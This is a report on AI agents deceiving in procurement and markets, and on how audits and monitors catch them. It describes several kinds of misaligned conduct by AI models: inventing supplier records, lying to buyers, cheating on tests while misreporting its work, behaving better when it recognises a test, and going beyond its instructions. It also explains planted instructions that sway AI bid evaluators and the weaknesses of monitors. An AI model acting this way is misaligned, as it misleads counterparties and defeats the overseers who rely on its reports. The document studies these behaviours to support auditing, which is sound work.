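Buying the second model from a different developer may not be enough. In the Microsoft study, planted instructions worked on models from both OpenAI and Alibaba. In the pricing study, one gloomy sentence lowered profits with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A different kind of evaluator is safer, such as a simple program that scores only the numbers on the form. The commentary had no effect on the rule-based pricing program in Lee and Park's experiment because the program never read it.

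The utility could send a bid to an official whenever the two evaluators differ by more than a few points. This would catch many planted instructions and much slanted prose, but not a false number on the form, which would mislead both evaluators equally. It would also delay honest firms whose strengths are hard to express in numbers, because the evaluators would disagree most about their bids.

Human review is the last check. Sagin describes it as one of the main protections in Brazilian courts, whose rules require a person to review whatever the AI produces. A water utility can't reread every bid in full, but its officials could reread the top two when the scores are close, say within five points. Even if planted text earned Northway all 60 quality points, its 32 price points would bring its total only to 92, four points above Calder's 88, so the officials would reread both bids.

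That protection disappears if one AI session reads both bids, because text in Northway's file could then lower Calder's score as well. If Northway scored 92 and Calder 80, the 12-point margin would be too wide to trigger the review. The utility should therefore score each bid in a separate session. It should also reread a random sample of clear wins, because a bidder could otherwise avoid review by manipulating the scores enough to win by a wide margin.

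The officials have to read the bids themselves and score them before they see the AI's ranking. If they read only the two-page summary, they may approve any distortion it contains. Even a careful reader will miss a well-made false certificate, so the register check still has to come first. The review's main burden on honest bidders is delay, perhaps a week or two on a ten-year contract.

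## Guarantees, penalties and liability for false claims

The utility could also require Northway to back its claimed five-year record with a deposit, which it would forfeit if someone showed that the claim was false. This is called a staked guarantee, or truth warrant. Damages and fines work similarly, but more slowly. If the penalty is large enough, lying loses money on average even when most lies go unnoticed.

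### When a guaranteed lie stops paying

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online market called TruthMarketTwin for their paper *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers trade for ten rounds. Each seller chooses whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying. The platform fixes the prices.

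| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $4 | $2 |
| Price when advertised as this quality | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |
| Deposit if the seller guarantees this quality | $8 | $2 |

An honest seller earns $4 on a high-quality unit. A seller who passes off a low-quality unit as high quality earns $6, because the unit costs $2 and sells for $8. The buyer gets a unit worth $4.

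If the seller guaranteed the false claim, the buyer can pay $1 to challenge it and collect the $8 deposit. The seller is then left with $6 − $8 = −$2. If p is the chance of a successful challenge, a guaranteed lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p is above one quarter, so honesty can be more profitable even if buyers miss most lies.

The threshold is one quarter, which is the $2 the liar saves on production divided by the $8 deposit. A $16 deposit would halve it to one eighth. The price does not affect the threshold, because honest and dishonest sellers charge the same.

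This calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge also takes the deposit from honest sellers with probability q, an honest seller earns 4 − 8q, and p must exceed q by at least 0.25 to deter lying. A judge who punishes 40% of lies and 20% of true claims therefore doesn't deter it.

The calculation also compares profit per unit, but each seller in the simulation has $18 a round to spend on production, enough for four high-quality units or nine low-quality ones. Selling nine low-quality units with false, guaranteed claims earns 54 − 72p dollars, while selling four high-quality units honestly earns $16. A seller who can sell everything is therefore deterred only if p is above about 53%.

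A bigger problem is that guarantees are optional, and a seller who lies without one still earns $6 if the good sells. The scheme works only if buyers avoid unguaranteed goods. If a share s of these goods sells, a lying seller earns an average of 8s − 2 dollars on each, because the $2 production cost is paid whether or not the good sells. That average falls below $4 only when buyers leave more than a quarter of these goods unsold, or more than half once the $18 budget applies.

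### What GPT-4o agents did

Lei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for every buyer and seller. They compared a market that had only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with one that also offered guarantees, and ran each market five times.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality units sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality units sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
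| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Most of the buyers' improvement came from the extra high-quality goods, which were worth about $594 to them. The fall in false sales saved them about $127.

The evidence that the deposits caused the change is weaker. In the market with guarantees, sellers made $84 from the 14 false sales, the full $6 on each. Unless the published totals leave out forfeited deposits, no seller lost one. The remaining lies either carried no guarantee or went unchallenged.

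Buyers also bought everything on offer, guaranteed or not, so the most profitable strategy was to lie without a guarantee every time. Ten sellers could have made 900 such sales in a run. GPT-4o did not follow this strategy, perhaps because the instructions in the guarantee market described the penalty for misleading claims. An agent trained only for profit, like the small bargaining model that became less honest as its prices improved, might discover it.

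The starting figure of 45.8 is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs with ratings only, sellers listed an average of 131.6 false units.

Lei and colleagues then posted messages to the sellers about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With guarantees, false sales fell from 7.4 to zero under the fee message and from 9.6 to 1.0 under the debt message. Under the price-war message they fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a price war squeezing honest sellers' margins. But the platform fixed all prices, so the message didn't change anyone's margin, and a real price cut would not change the one-quarter threshold. The sellers may simply have reacted to the wording, as the pricing agents in the previous section did to one gloomy sentence.

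### An earlier test with human buyers

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested staked guarantees on 250 people in the United States. A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes the experiment in more detail. Participants played up to seven rounds as buyers and could choose up to three of seven products in each round. Half saw only ratings, and the other half also saw which claims carried a guarantee.

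A guarantee raised a product's sales by about 0.31 units a round, nearly twice the effect of a one-point improvement in its rating, and brought its first sale forward by more than three rounds. This would help an honest new seller with no ratings.

The buyers were still worse off than those in the ratings-only market. A guaranteed product cost $12 instead of $10, which reduced the gain on a good purchase from $4 to $2, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers also paid to challenge true claims, hoping to win the deposit. In TruthMarketTwin, guaranteed goods cost no more than other goods, which helps to explain why buyers did better there.

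The experiment provides little evidence on whether guarantees make AI sellers honest. Lei and colleagues describe its sellers as driven by language models, but the working paper lists seven scripted bots, including one that always cheats and one that switches to poor goods after each sale. An infallible computer judged every challenge. The working paper reports that false claims fell but includes a note that this still "needs statistical testing".

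### Ratings, complaints and mediators

Most online markets rely on reputation instead of deposits. To see how AI sellers might exploit it, Lei and colleagues asked each seller a set of two-option questions every round:

- All of them would sell poor goods in the final round, when their rating no longer mattered.
- In 63.4% of answers, a seller with bad reviews would return under a new identity.
- In 43.4%, a new seller would cheat before buyers had any ratings to go on.
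- In 23.2%, a seller would cut prices to build up a good rating quickly.
- In 16.2%, a seller would cheat during the delay before new ratings appeared.

These questions were hypothetical, and some were leading. The one about new identities told sellers they had already committed fraud. But the sellers also acted on some of these ideas, resetting their identities about 11 times per run. Lei and colleagues cite research showing similar behavior among people on eBay, where negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. A deposit is better suited to this problem, because a seller can lose it in the last round as easily as in the first.

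Reputation can still help where a platform cannot check a claim, such as whether a shirt is organic. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that uses only buyers' complaints. About 5% of satisfied buyers in their simulation complain by mistake, so the penalty ignores complaint rates below 7.5%. Above that level, a seller's rating falls in proportion to the excess. The penalty is up to 4.6 times as severe for top-rated sellers, because buyers check those sellers' claims less carefully. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

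The penalty protected buyers by steering them away from liars, but by itself it barely changed how much the AI sellers lied. Telling them to be honest didn't work well either. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the product features they added were false. Lying fell sharply only when software responded to a drop in a seller's rating by prompting the agent to reconsider its recent changes. With this reminder, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models, 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An AI seller may therefore need help connecting a penalty with the lie that caused it, but a dishonest firm has no reason to install the reminder.

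*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a wider range of rules. In its simulation, 18 agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Any agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen gradually added 16 "trolls", programs that always cheated. The last column shows the average honest agent's total gains over all 200 rounds.

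| Rule | How it works | Honest agents' gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral system carries out the trade if both sides agree | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop cheats and look for new partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed deal pays a penalty | 1,130 |
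| Global reputation | Everyone sees each agent's trust score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to bring a case | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Mediation did best because it was free and made cheating impossible once both sides had opted in. Contracts, the rule most like a staked guarantee, did worse than communication alone. Agents were reluctant to sign anything with a penalty clause, so they completed 2,717 trades under contracts and 12,563 without them. They also broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due.

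This ranking is tentative because Ng and Shen ran each rule only once. They also measured failure to deliver, not false claims. In the pump tender, a mediator could hold the utility's payment until an inspector had counted and tested 200 pumps, but this would not expose the invented five-year record.

Ng and Shen's strongest attack on mediation used epistemic manipulation. AI-driven trolls sent honest agents messages about real trades and added accusations nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also flooded the market with bait offers. The attack cut honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but an early, clumsy version raised them by 14%, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

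The evidence for liability also comes from a simulation. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents sold expert services, like a mechanic who both diagnoses a fault and repairs it. When buyers and experts met only once, most markets collapsed because buyers stayed away. When a liability rule forced experts to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part, although experts could still overcharge. Over 16 rounds, letting buyers recognise experts they had dealt with before had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty. However, the software enforced liability perfectly by making it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, while courts are slower and make mistakes.

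### Who answers for an agent's false statement

Software is not a legal person, so the utility would have to sue Northway, not its agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that under US law such an agent can form contracts for its user but cannot be liable for them.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to *The Bot Gave Away the Store* in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law. PYMNTS reports that California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI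 itself caused the harm, although the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

Northway may try to pass the cost on to the company that supplied its agent. Astris Law warns on its page *AI Agent Liability* that suppliers' terms usually leave this risk with the customer. But these terms don't bind outsiders, who may be able to sue the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let discrimination claims proceed against a company whose AI tools screened job applicants for employers, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes.

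Responsibility is harder to trace when an agent secretly serves someone other than its user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers with hidden influence over an agent. If a pump maker paid a developer to make the developer's buying agents favour certain pumps, the utility might never learn that it had grounds to sue.

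### When nobody told the agent to lie

Suppose Northway's managers asked only for a winning bid, and the agent invented the five-year record without their knowledge. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes how AI agents weaken the link between human intent and a system's behaviour, which makes existing law harder to apply. How much this matters depends on the type of legal claim. The main options in US law are roughly as follows.

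| Claim | What the other side must prove about Northway |
|---|---|
| Fraud | It knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true |
| False Claims Act | It knew, deliberately avoided knowing, or recklessly ignored the risk |
| Negligent misrepresentation | It failed to take reasonable care |
| Breach of a warranty in the contract | Nothing about its state of mind |

If a seller's claims are written into the contract, the buyer does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive. For example, if the contract includes the claim that twelve utilities have run the pumps for five years, the buyer needs to prove only that the claim is untrue and what it lost as a result. A buyer should therefore copy the claims that decided the award into the contract.

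Managers who didn't know about a lie when it was told can also become responsible for it later. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. Northway would be in a weak position if it discovered the false record and kept the contract.

Consumer law often doesn't require intent either. An Australian court ordered the hotel-booking site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers, including through its ranking algorithm, according to Astris Law. Criminal law is less suited to AI agents. Forkast's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously* criticises a US executive order of June 2026 on prosecuting AI misuse for assuming that a person is directing the agent.

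Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. It applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion does not have to be intended, although the meaning of "purposefully" is still open to dispute.

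The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most everyday sales lies, such as an invented quote that saves a few cents on a soda. The ban also protects people, not software, so it is unclear whether it covers white text that fools a ranking AI and affects the officials only through the ranking they receive.

### False claims in public contracts

Public buyers in the United States have a stronger remedy in the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for federal money. A firm that breaks it owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, which gives Northway's staff a reason to report a lie that no outsider would find.

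The earlier deterrence calculation applies here too. Suppose the federal government is paying for the pumps, Northway's lie costs the government $2 million, and Northway makes $1 million in profit from the contract. Triple damages are $6 million, so Northway should expect to lose money by lying if the chance of being caught is above one in six.

The case would probably depend on whether the firm was reckless. A firm takes an obvious risk if it knows that AI agents sometimes invent facts but submits a bid that one wrote without checking it. The vending-machine tests make that risk harder to deny. A firm that checks each factual claim against its own records has a much better defence, even if it misses one false claim.

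EU procurement rules set a milder penalty that requires less proof. An authority may exclude a bidder that negligently provides misleading information which could materially influence the award, without having to prove fraud. An excluded bidder loses the contract, but one that would have lost anyway gives up little by making a misleading claim.

Firms can also prevent some lies instead of paying for them afterwards. Desai (2026) argues that software design can address several of these concerns more effectively than the law can discipline a human agent. For example, Northway could let its agent cite only test results from a database that an engineer has approved.

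### Where penalties stop working

Penalties don't deter false claims that nobody can prove false. If Northway makes $1 million from a lie and the utility has a 1% chance of proving it, the deposit would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. Claims such as "our engineers respond faster than anyone else's" are too vague to guarantee, so the utility should give them no points.

Even a checkable claim needs a reliable judge, and the way a market pays for evidence affects how reliable its judgments are. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market whose monitors gathered evidence for settling contracts. Paying monitors per report filled the record with repeats and raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per run.

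Deposits also work less well when harm appears late. Suppose the utility has a 20% chance of proving over ten years that Northway lied about how long its seals last. The deposit must then be more than $5 million, and at 6% interest, tying up that much money costs $300,000 a year. Honest bidders pay this cost too and will add it to their prices. Suing later avoids the cost, but by then Northway may have closed, or the bidder may turn out to have been a shell company with no assets.

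Large deposits also exclude small firms. If Calder can't raise $5 million, it drops out, and Northway can raise its price. An insurer could put up the money for a fee and would have its own reason to check Calder's claims, but it might charge a new firm a high fee because it has no track record.

A much smaller deposit is enough when the buyer can check a claim quickly. Calling the twelve utilities on Northway's list might expose the invented record 80% of the time. A deposit of just over $1.25 million would then remove the expected profit, and the buyer could return it within a month.

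A bidder that makes true but selective claims keeps its deposit unless the utility also requires a guarantee that the bid lists every trial. Northway's omission of five trials would make that guarantee false. US law already penalizes some omissions. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a misleading half-truth can violate the False Claims Act if what it leaves out is important enough to the government's decision to pay. Enforcement would still require someone to discover that the other five trials took place.

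## Adversarial audits of AI agents

Deposits and lawsuits deter a lie only if someone is likely to discover it in a real deal. An adversarial audit tests beforehand whether an agent will lie, using a mock deal in which the auditor knows all the facts and gives the agent a reason to cheat. A few hundred mock tenders might have shown the water utility that Northway's agent makes up service records whenever an honest bid would lose.

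### Running an audit on a bidding agent

The auditor starts by writing down what the agent must not do, precisely enough that two graders would agree on most cases. A rule such as "no deception" is too vague. For the pump tender, the list could prohibit statements about the pumps, past customers or rivals that contradict the agent's own files, answers that leave out failed trials when the form asks for all of them, and text that people can't see. The agent could still bluff about its lowest acceptable price, which counts as hard bargaining.

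Next, the auditor builds a realistic tender, with seven trial reports (two good and five bad), a customer list, a scoring formula and a rival's price. The agent should get the same instructions, file formats and software tools that it uses at work. Anthropic tested this approach with an automated auditor that looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Adding system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised the share of realism comparisons the audits won from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking they found.

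The scoring also has to be secure. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents able to run code or go online have many unintended ways to pass a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search the test environment for files with names like "grader.py". If Northway's agent could open the auditor's answer key, a clean result would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside the test.

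An agent that can win honestly has no reason to cheat, so the auditor sets the rival's price low enough that an honest bid loses by two points. The agent also needs an opportunity to cheat, such as a free-text box that nobody seems to check. To separate the effects of the losing bid and the unchecked box, the auditor could split 300 runs into four groups of 75, with both, only the losing bid, only the unchecked box, or neither. If the agent invents records of past work only when it has both, telling bidders that officials will phone their past customers may remove enough of the opportunity to stop it.

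The auditor should vary the counterparties too. In Andon Labs' vending tests, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't lie to suppliers but tricked its rivals, so an audit that used only suppliers would have missed the deception. In the mock tender, some buyers could be people and others AI evaluators. Some could ask how many trials Northway ran, while others ask no questions.

During each run, software saves everything the agent writes and everything it had read by that point. The auditor then compares each factual statement with the planted files. This helps distinguish lies from mistakes, because an agent that writes "five years" after reading "two years" is more likely to be lying than one that never saw the right figure. To catch omissions, the auditor separately lists facts that the agent had and the form asked for but the bid left out.

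A language model can do the first round of grading while people check a sample of its verdicts, but people can wrongly overrule the grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through a benchmark for cheating. The automated graders flagged a few runs, and on a first skim the flags seemed wrong because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers different from those in its code. A reviewer therefore has to check the agent's statements against the record, even when they sound sincere.

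Asking an agent whether it cheated cannot replace an adversarial audit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several models for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all of them attempted it and that they did not reliably disclose it.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send the agent messages and read its replies. The utility could get this access with an ordinary account on the agent's platform. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access gives direct evidence about the system, works with any kind of model, and lets the auditor try situations that haven't come up yet. It also carries less risk than deeper access.

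According to the paper, the results are also guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is a reasonable assumption for a credit-scoring program that gives the same application the same score every time, but it is not safe for an agent that may be able to tell a mock tender from a real one.

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act, and an auditor can search it for an intention to mislead that the model's messages may not show. In Andon Labs' tests, for example, someone who read only Claude Fable 5's emails might have taken its price-fixing plan for a clumsy business proposal, but the model wrote in its reasoning that the plan had "plausible deniability".

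*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring models' written reasoning but warns that this misses some misconduct and may not remain possible. There are already signs that it is becoming less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

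An auditor with white-box access to a model, meaning access to its internals, can also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a serious audit needs white-box access. It lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that trigger misconduct, look for internal signs of misconduct, and retrain a copy of the model to see whether suppressed behaviour returns.

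Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a small model less honest by rewarding it only for its share of the gains, so an auditor who found that kind of reward in a bargaining agent's training records would have a warning sign before running any tests.

### How often auditors find a hidden behaviour

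Researchers test auditors by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and seeing whether the auditors can find out how. In an early demonstration, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it.

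Human teams can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in two ways and discouraged confessions in two ways, which produced 56 models. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

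| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus opening words that the model must use in its answer, written by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

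The helper AI made a large difference. When the investigator had to write the raw text itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, largely because in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. Petri's results distracted the investigator, which spent its time on leads such as self-preservation. The honesty adjustment often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

Success also depended heavily on how the experimenters had trained the model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It fell to 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and were then penalised for revealing it. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group. A bargaining agent trained on its own negotiations probably has more in common with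 this group.

One planted behaviour shows why an auditor should vary the counterparties. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and ordinary chat rarely exposed this. The investigator did much better when it could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked for Anthropic. This exposed the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs. Similarly, a bidding agent that misleads only small utilities could pass an audit in which every mock buyer is a big city.

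These results may understate what a procurement auditor could do, because the auditor would know which conduct to look for and could use a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5. However, Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops by itself.

White-box tools helped less than Casper and colleagues' argument might lead readers to expect. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest models and lowered it for the hardest. With one of them, which breaks activations down into recognisable topics, the investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one, but two of the prompting tools raised the count to 15. Still, these results depend on how well one investigator used the tools, and outputs alone are sometimes not enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an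 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors with black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If an agent breaks the rules in a share r of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − r)^n. For a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no violations in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other large samples with no violations, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of runs.

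The last column below applies each rate to 4,000 negotiations, roughly the number that Vertice's purchasing agent has carried out.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Deceptive negotiations in 4,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 1,572 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 380 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |

Running a long simulation many times is expensive. According to TechFeed, one run of a vending-machine simulation uses 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so 300 runs would use at least 18 billion. A mock tender can be much shorter than a simulation of this kind.

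The 1% limit also rises quickly if the audit has flaws. If only 75 of the 300 runs combined pressure with opportunity, the limit for that combination is about 4%. If the auditor ran 30 tenders ten times each, and the agent behaves much the same way each time it sees a given tender, the effective sample is closer to 30 runs than 300. If the graders miss half of all lies, a clean record shows only that the rate is below 2%.

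Even a perfect audit measures only how often an agent cheats in the auditor's mock tenders. These usually offer more temptation to cheat than real tenders, which makes a clean result more reassuring, but the audit can't detect kinds of cheating that the agent had no chance to try. Applying the result to real tenders also requires assuming that the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests.

### When the agent recognises the test

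Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a coding task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference with Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%.

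This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Cheating on a coding task is also different from lying to a supplier. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on another task, where the scoring had flaws that were not planted as a trap. Peralice's impression is that the model lies and exaggerates about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and is mainly better at avoiding traps. If so, auditors should make the temptation look like an ordinary defect, such as a half-finished customer list, rather than a folder labelled "Calder's confidential bid".

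Fable 5.2 was roughly five times less likely to cheat in a test it recognised. If the same were true of Northway's agent, 300 clean runs would put its cheating rate in real tenders below 5%, rather than below 1%. An agent that recognised every test and always behaved well in them would also pass 3,000 runs.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested suggest that this awareness can cause good behaviour. Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that removing it increases covert misconduct and adding it reduces misconduct. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar result from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in the company's standard tests, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested. This makes the original 0% very hard to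 believe, though an auditor should be careful about treating 8% as the true rate, since the honesty adjustment in AuditBench produced false confessions.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, as when Fable 5 considered skipping a refund to simulated customers. It is therefore important to measure both the size and direction of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for providing little of this information about Mythos 5.2. The model's system card, the safety report released with it, links awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts but gives little information about how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

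An auditor can estimate how much being tested changes an agent's behavior by running the same tender with and without a line announcing a test. If the behavior differs greatly, the audit results can't be trusted. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have treated both runs as tests.

Published tests are especially easy for agents to recognise. 新智元 reports that when Fable 5.2 ran a simulated vending machine, it recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. Auditors therefore need new test tenders, which they could base on old bids that were never made public.

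### Why two assessments of Opus 5 disagreed

Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models, yet the model invented supplier bids in Andon Labs' test, as TechRepublic reported. A good average can hide that kind of lying. Suppose an assessment has 1,000 conversations, 20 of which involve bargaining for profit. Model A lies in half of those 20 and in 1% of the rest, or about 20 conversations in total. Model B never lies when bargaining but lies in 4% of the rest, or about 39 conversations. Model A has the better average but is a far worse choice for a purchasing department.

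Longer audits also give a model more chances to lie. If a model lies in one message out of a thousand, an audit conversation in which it writes ten messages has about a 1% chance of containing a lie, while a simulated year in which it writes 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Andon's examples establish that Opus 5 lied during its runs, which is compatible with a low rate per message.

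Evaluation awareness may have contributed. According to figures cheema cites, it shaped a choice in 32% of the transcripts from Opus 5's audit. The model could have behaved well in those conversations because it saw them as tests of its ethics, and badly with the vending machine because it saw that as a contest to make money. In that case, neither result may predict what it would do with a real supplier.

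A company that wants an agent to negotiate should give more weight to Andon's result, which comes from a task closer to the company's own. It should also ask the developer for the deception rate in negotiations alone and the number of runs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a favourable assessment, but bias isn't needed to explain this disagreement.

### An audit that stopped a release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed in late September that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says the model would have done more complex tasks in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex with less human help. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's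 head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. The model also went beyond its instructions without checking back.

This case is good evidence that testing can still catch deception in a leading model, and that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of it. It also gives a reason not to rely on an old audit after a model update, since GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, never lied in Andon's vending tests. But OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself, so the case doesn't show what would happen at a company with less money or more pressure to launch.

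The effect of an audit also depends on what the developer does with models that fail. Suppose that out of 100 models, 80 are honest, ten deceive people even in tests, and ten deceive people only when they don't expect a test. If the developer rejects the ten that fail, 90 models remain, of which 11% are hidden deceivers. If the developer instead retrains the ten until they pass, and half of them learn to recognise the test while the other half become honest, all 100 pass and 15% are hidden deceivers. An auditor should therefore keep some tests secret from the developer and never let anyone train on them.

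### What interpretability monitors can add

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations. Their methods could help most where an agent's outputs and written reasoning show no sign of a problem, for example if the agent recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding descriptions that preserve more information. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. AI investigators with the tool also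 outperformed those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, but a description could still be fluent and partly wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. An auditor who reads "the agent knows this record is invented" should likewise look for the real record in the agent's files before accusing anyone.

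The same techniques can also monitor an agent while it works. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's concern about models reasoning without writing it down makes improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors more urgent. A day earlier, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) had warned that many AI monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

False alarms would be a problem even for a fairly good monitor. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's messages contains a lie, and the monitor catches 90% of lies but also flags 1% of honest messages. In 100,000 messages, it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. That is accurate enough to choose which messages a person should check, but not to disqualify a bidder automatically.

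The other obstacle is that the water utility can't read the activations of Northway's agent, and Northway probably can't either if it rents the model from a developer. The utility could require in the tender that the developer run the monitor and send any alarms to an independent auditor. If the agent is built on an open model, the auditor could run the monitor directly, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several such models.

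## What field experiments show about auditors

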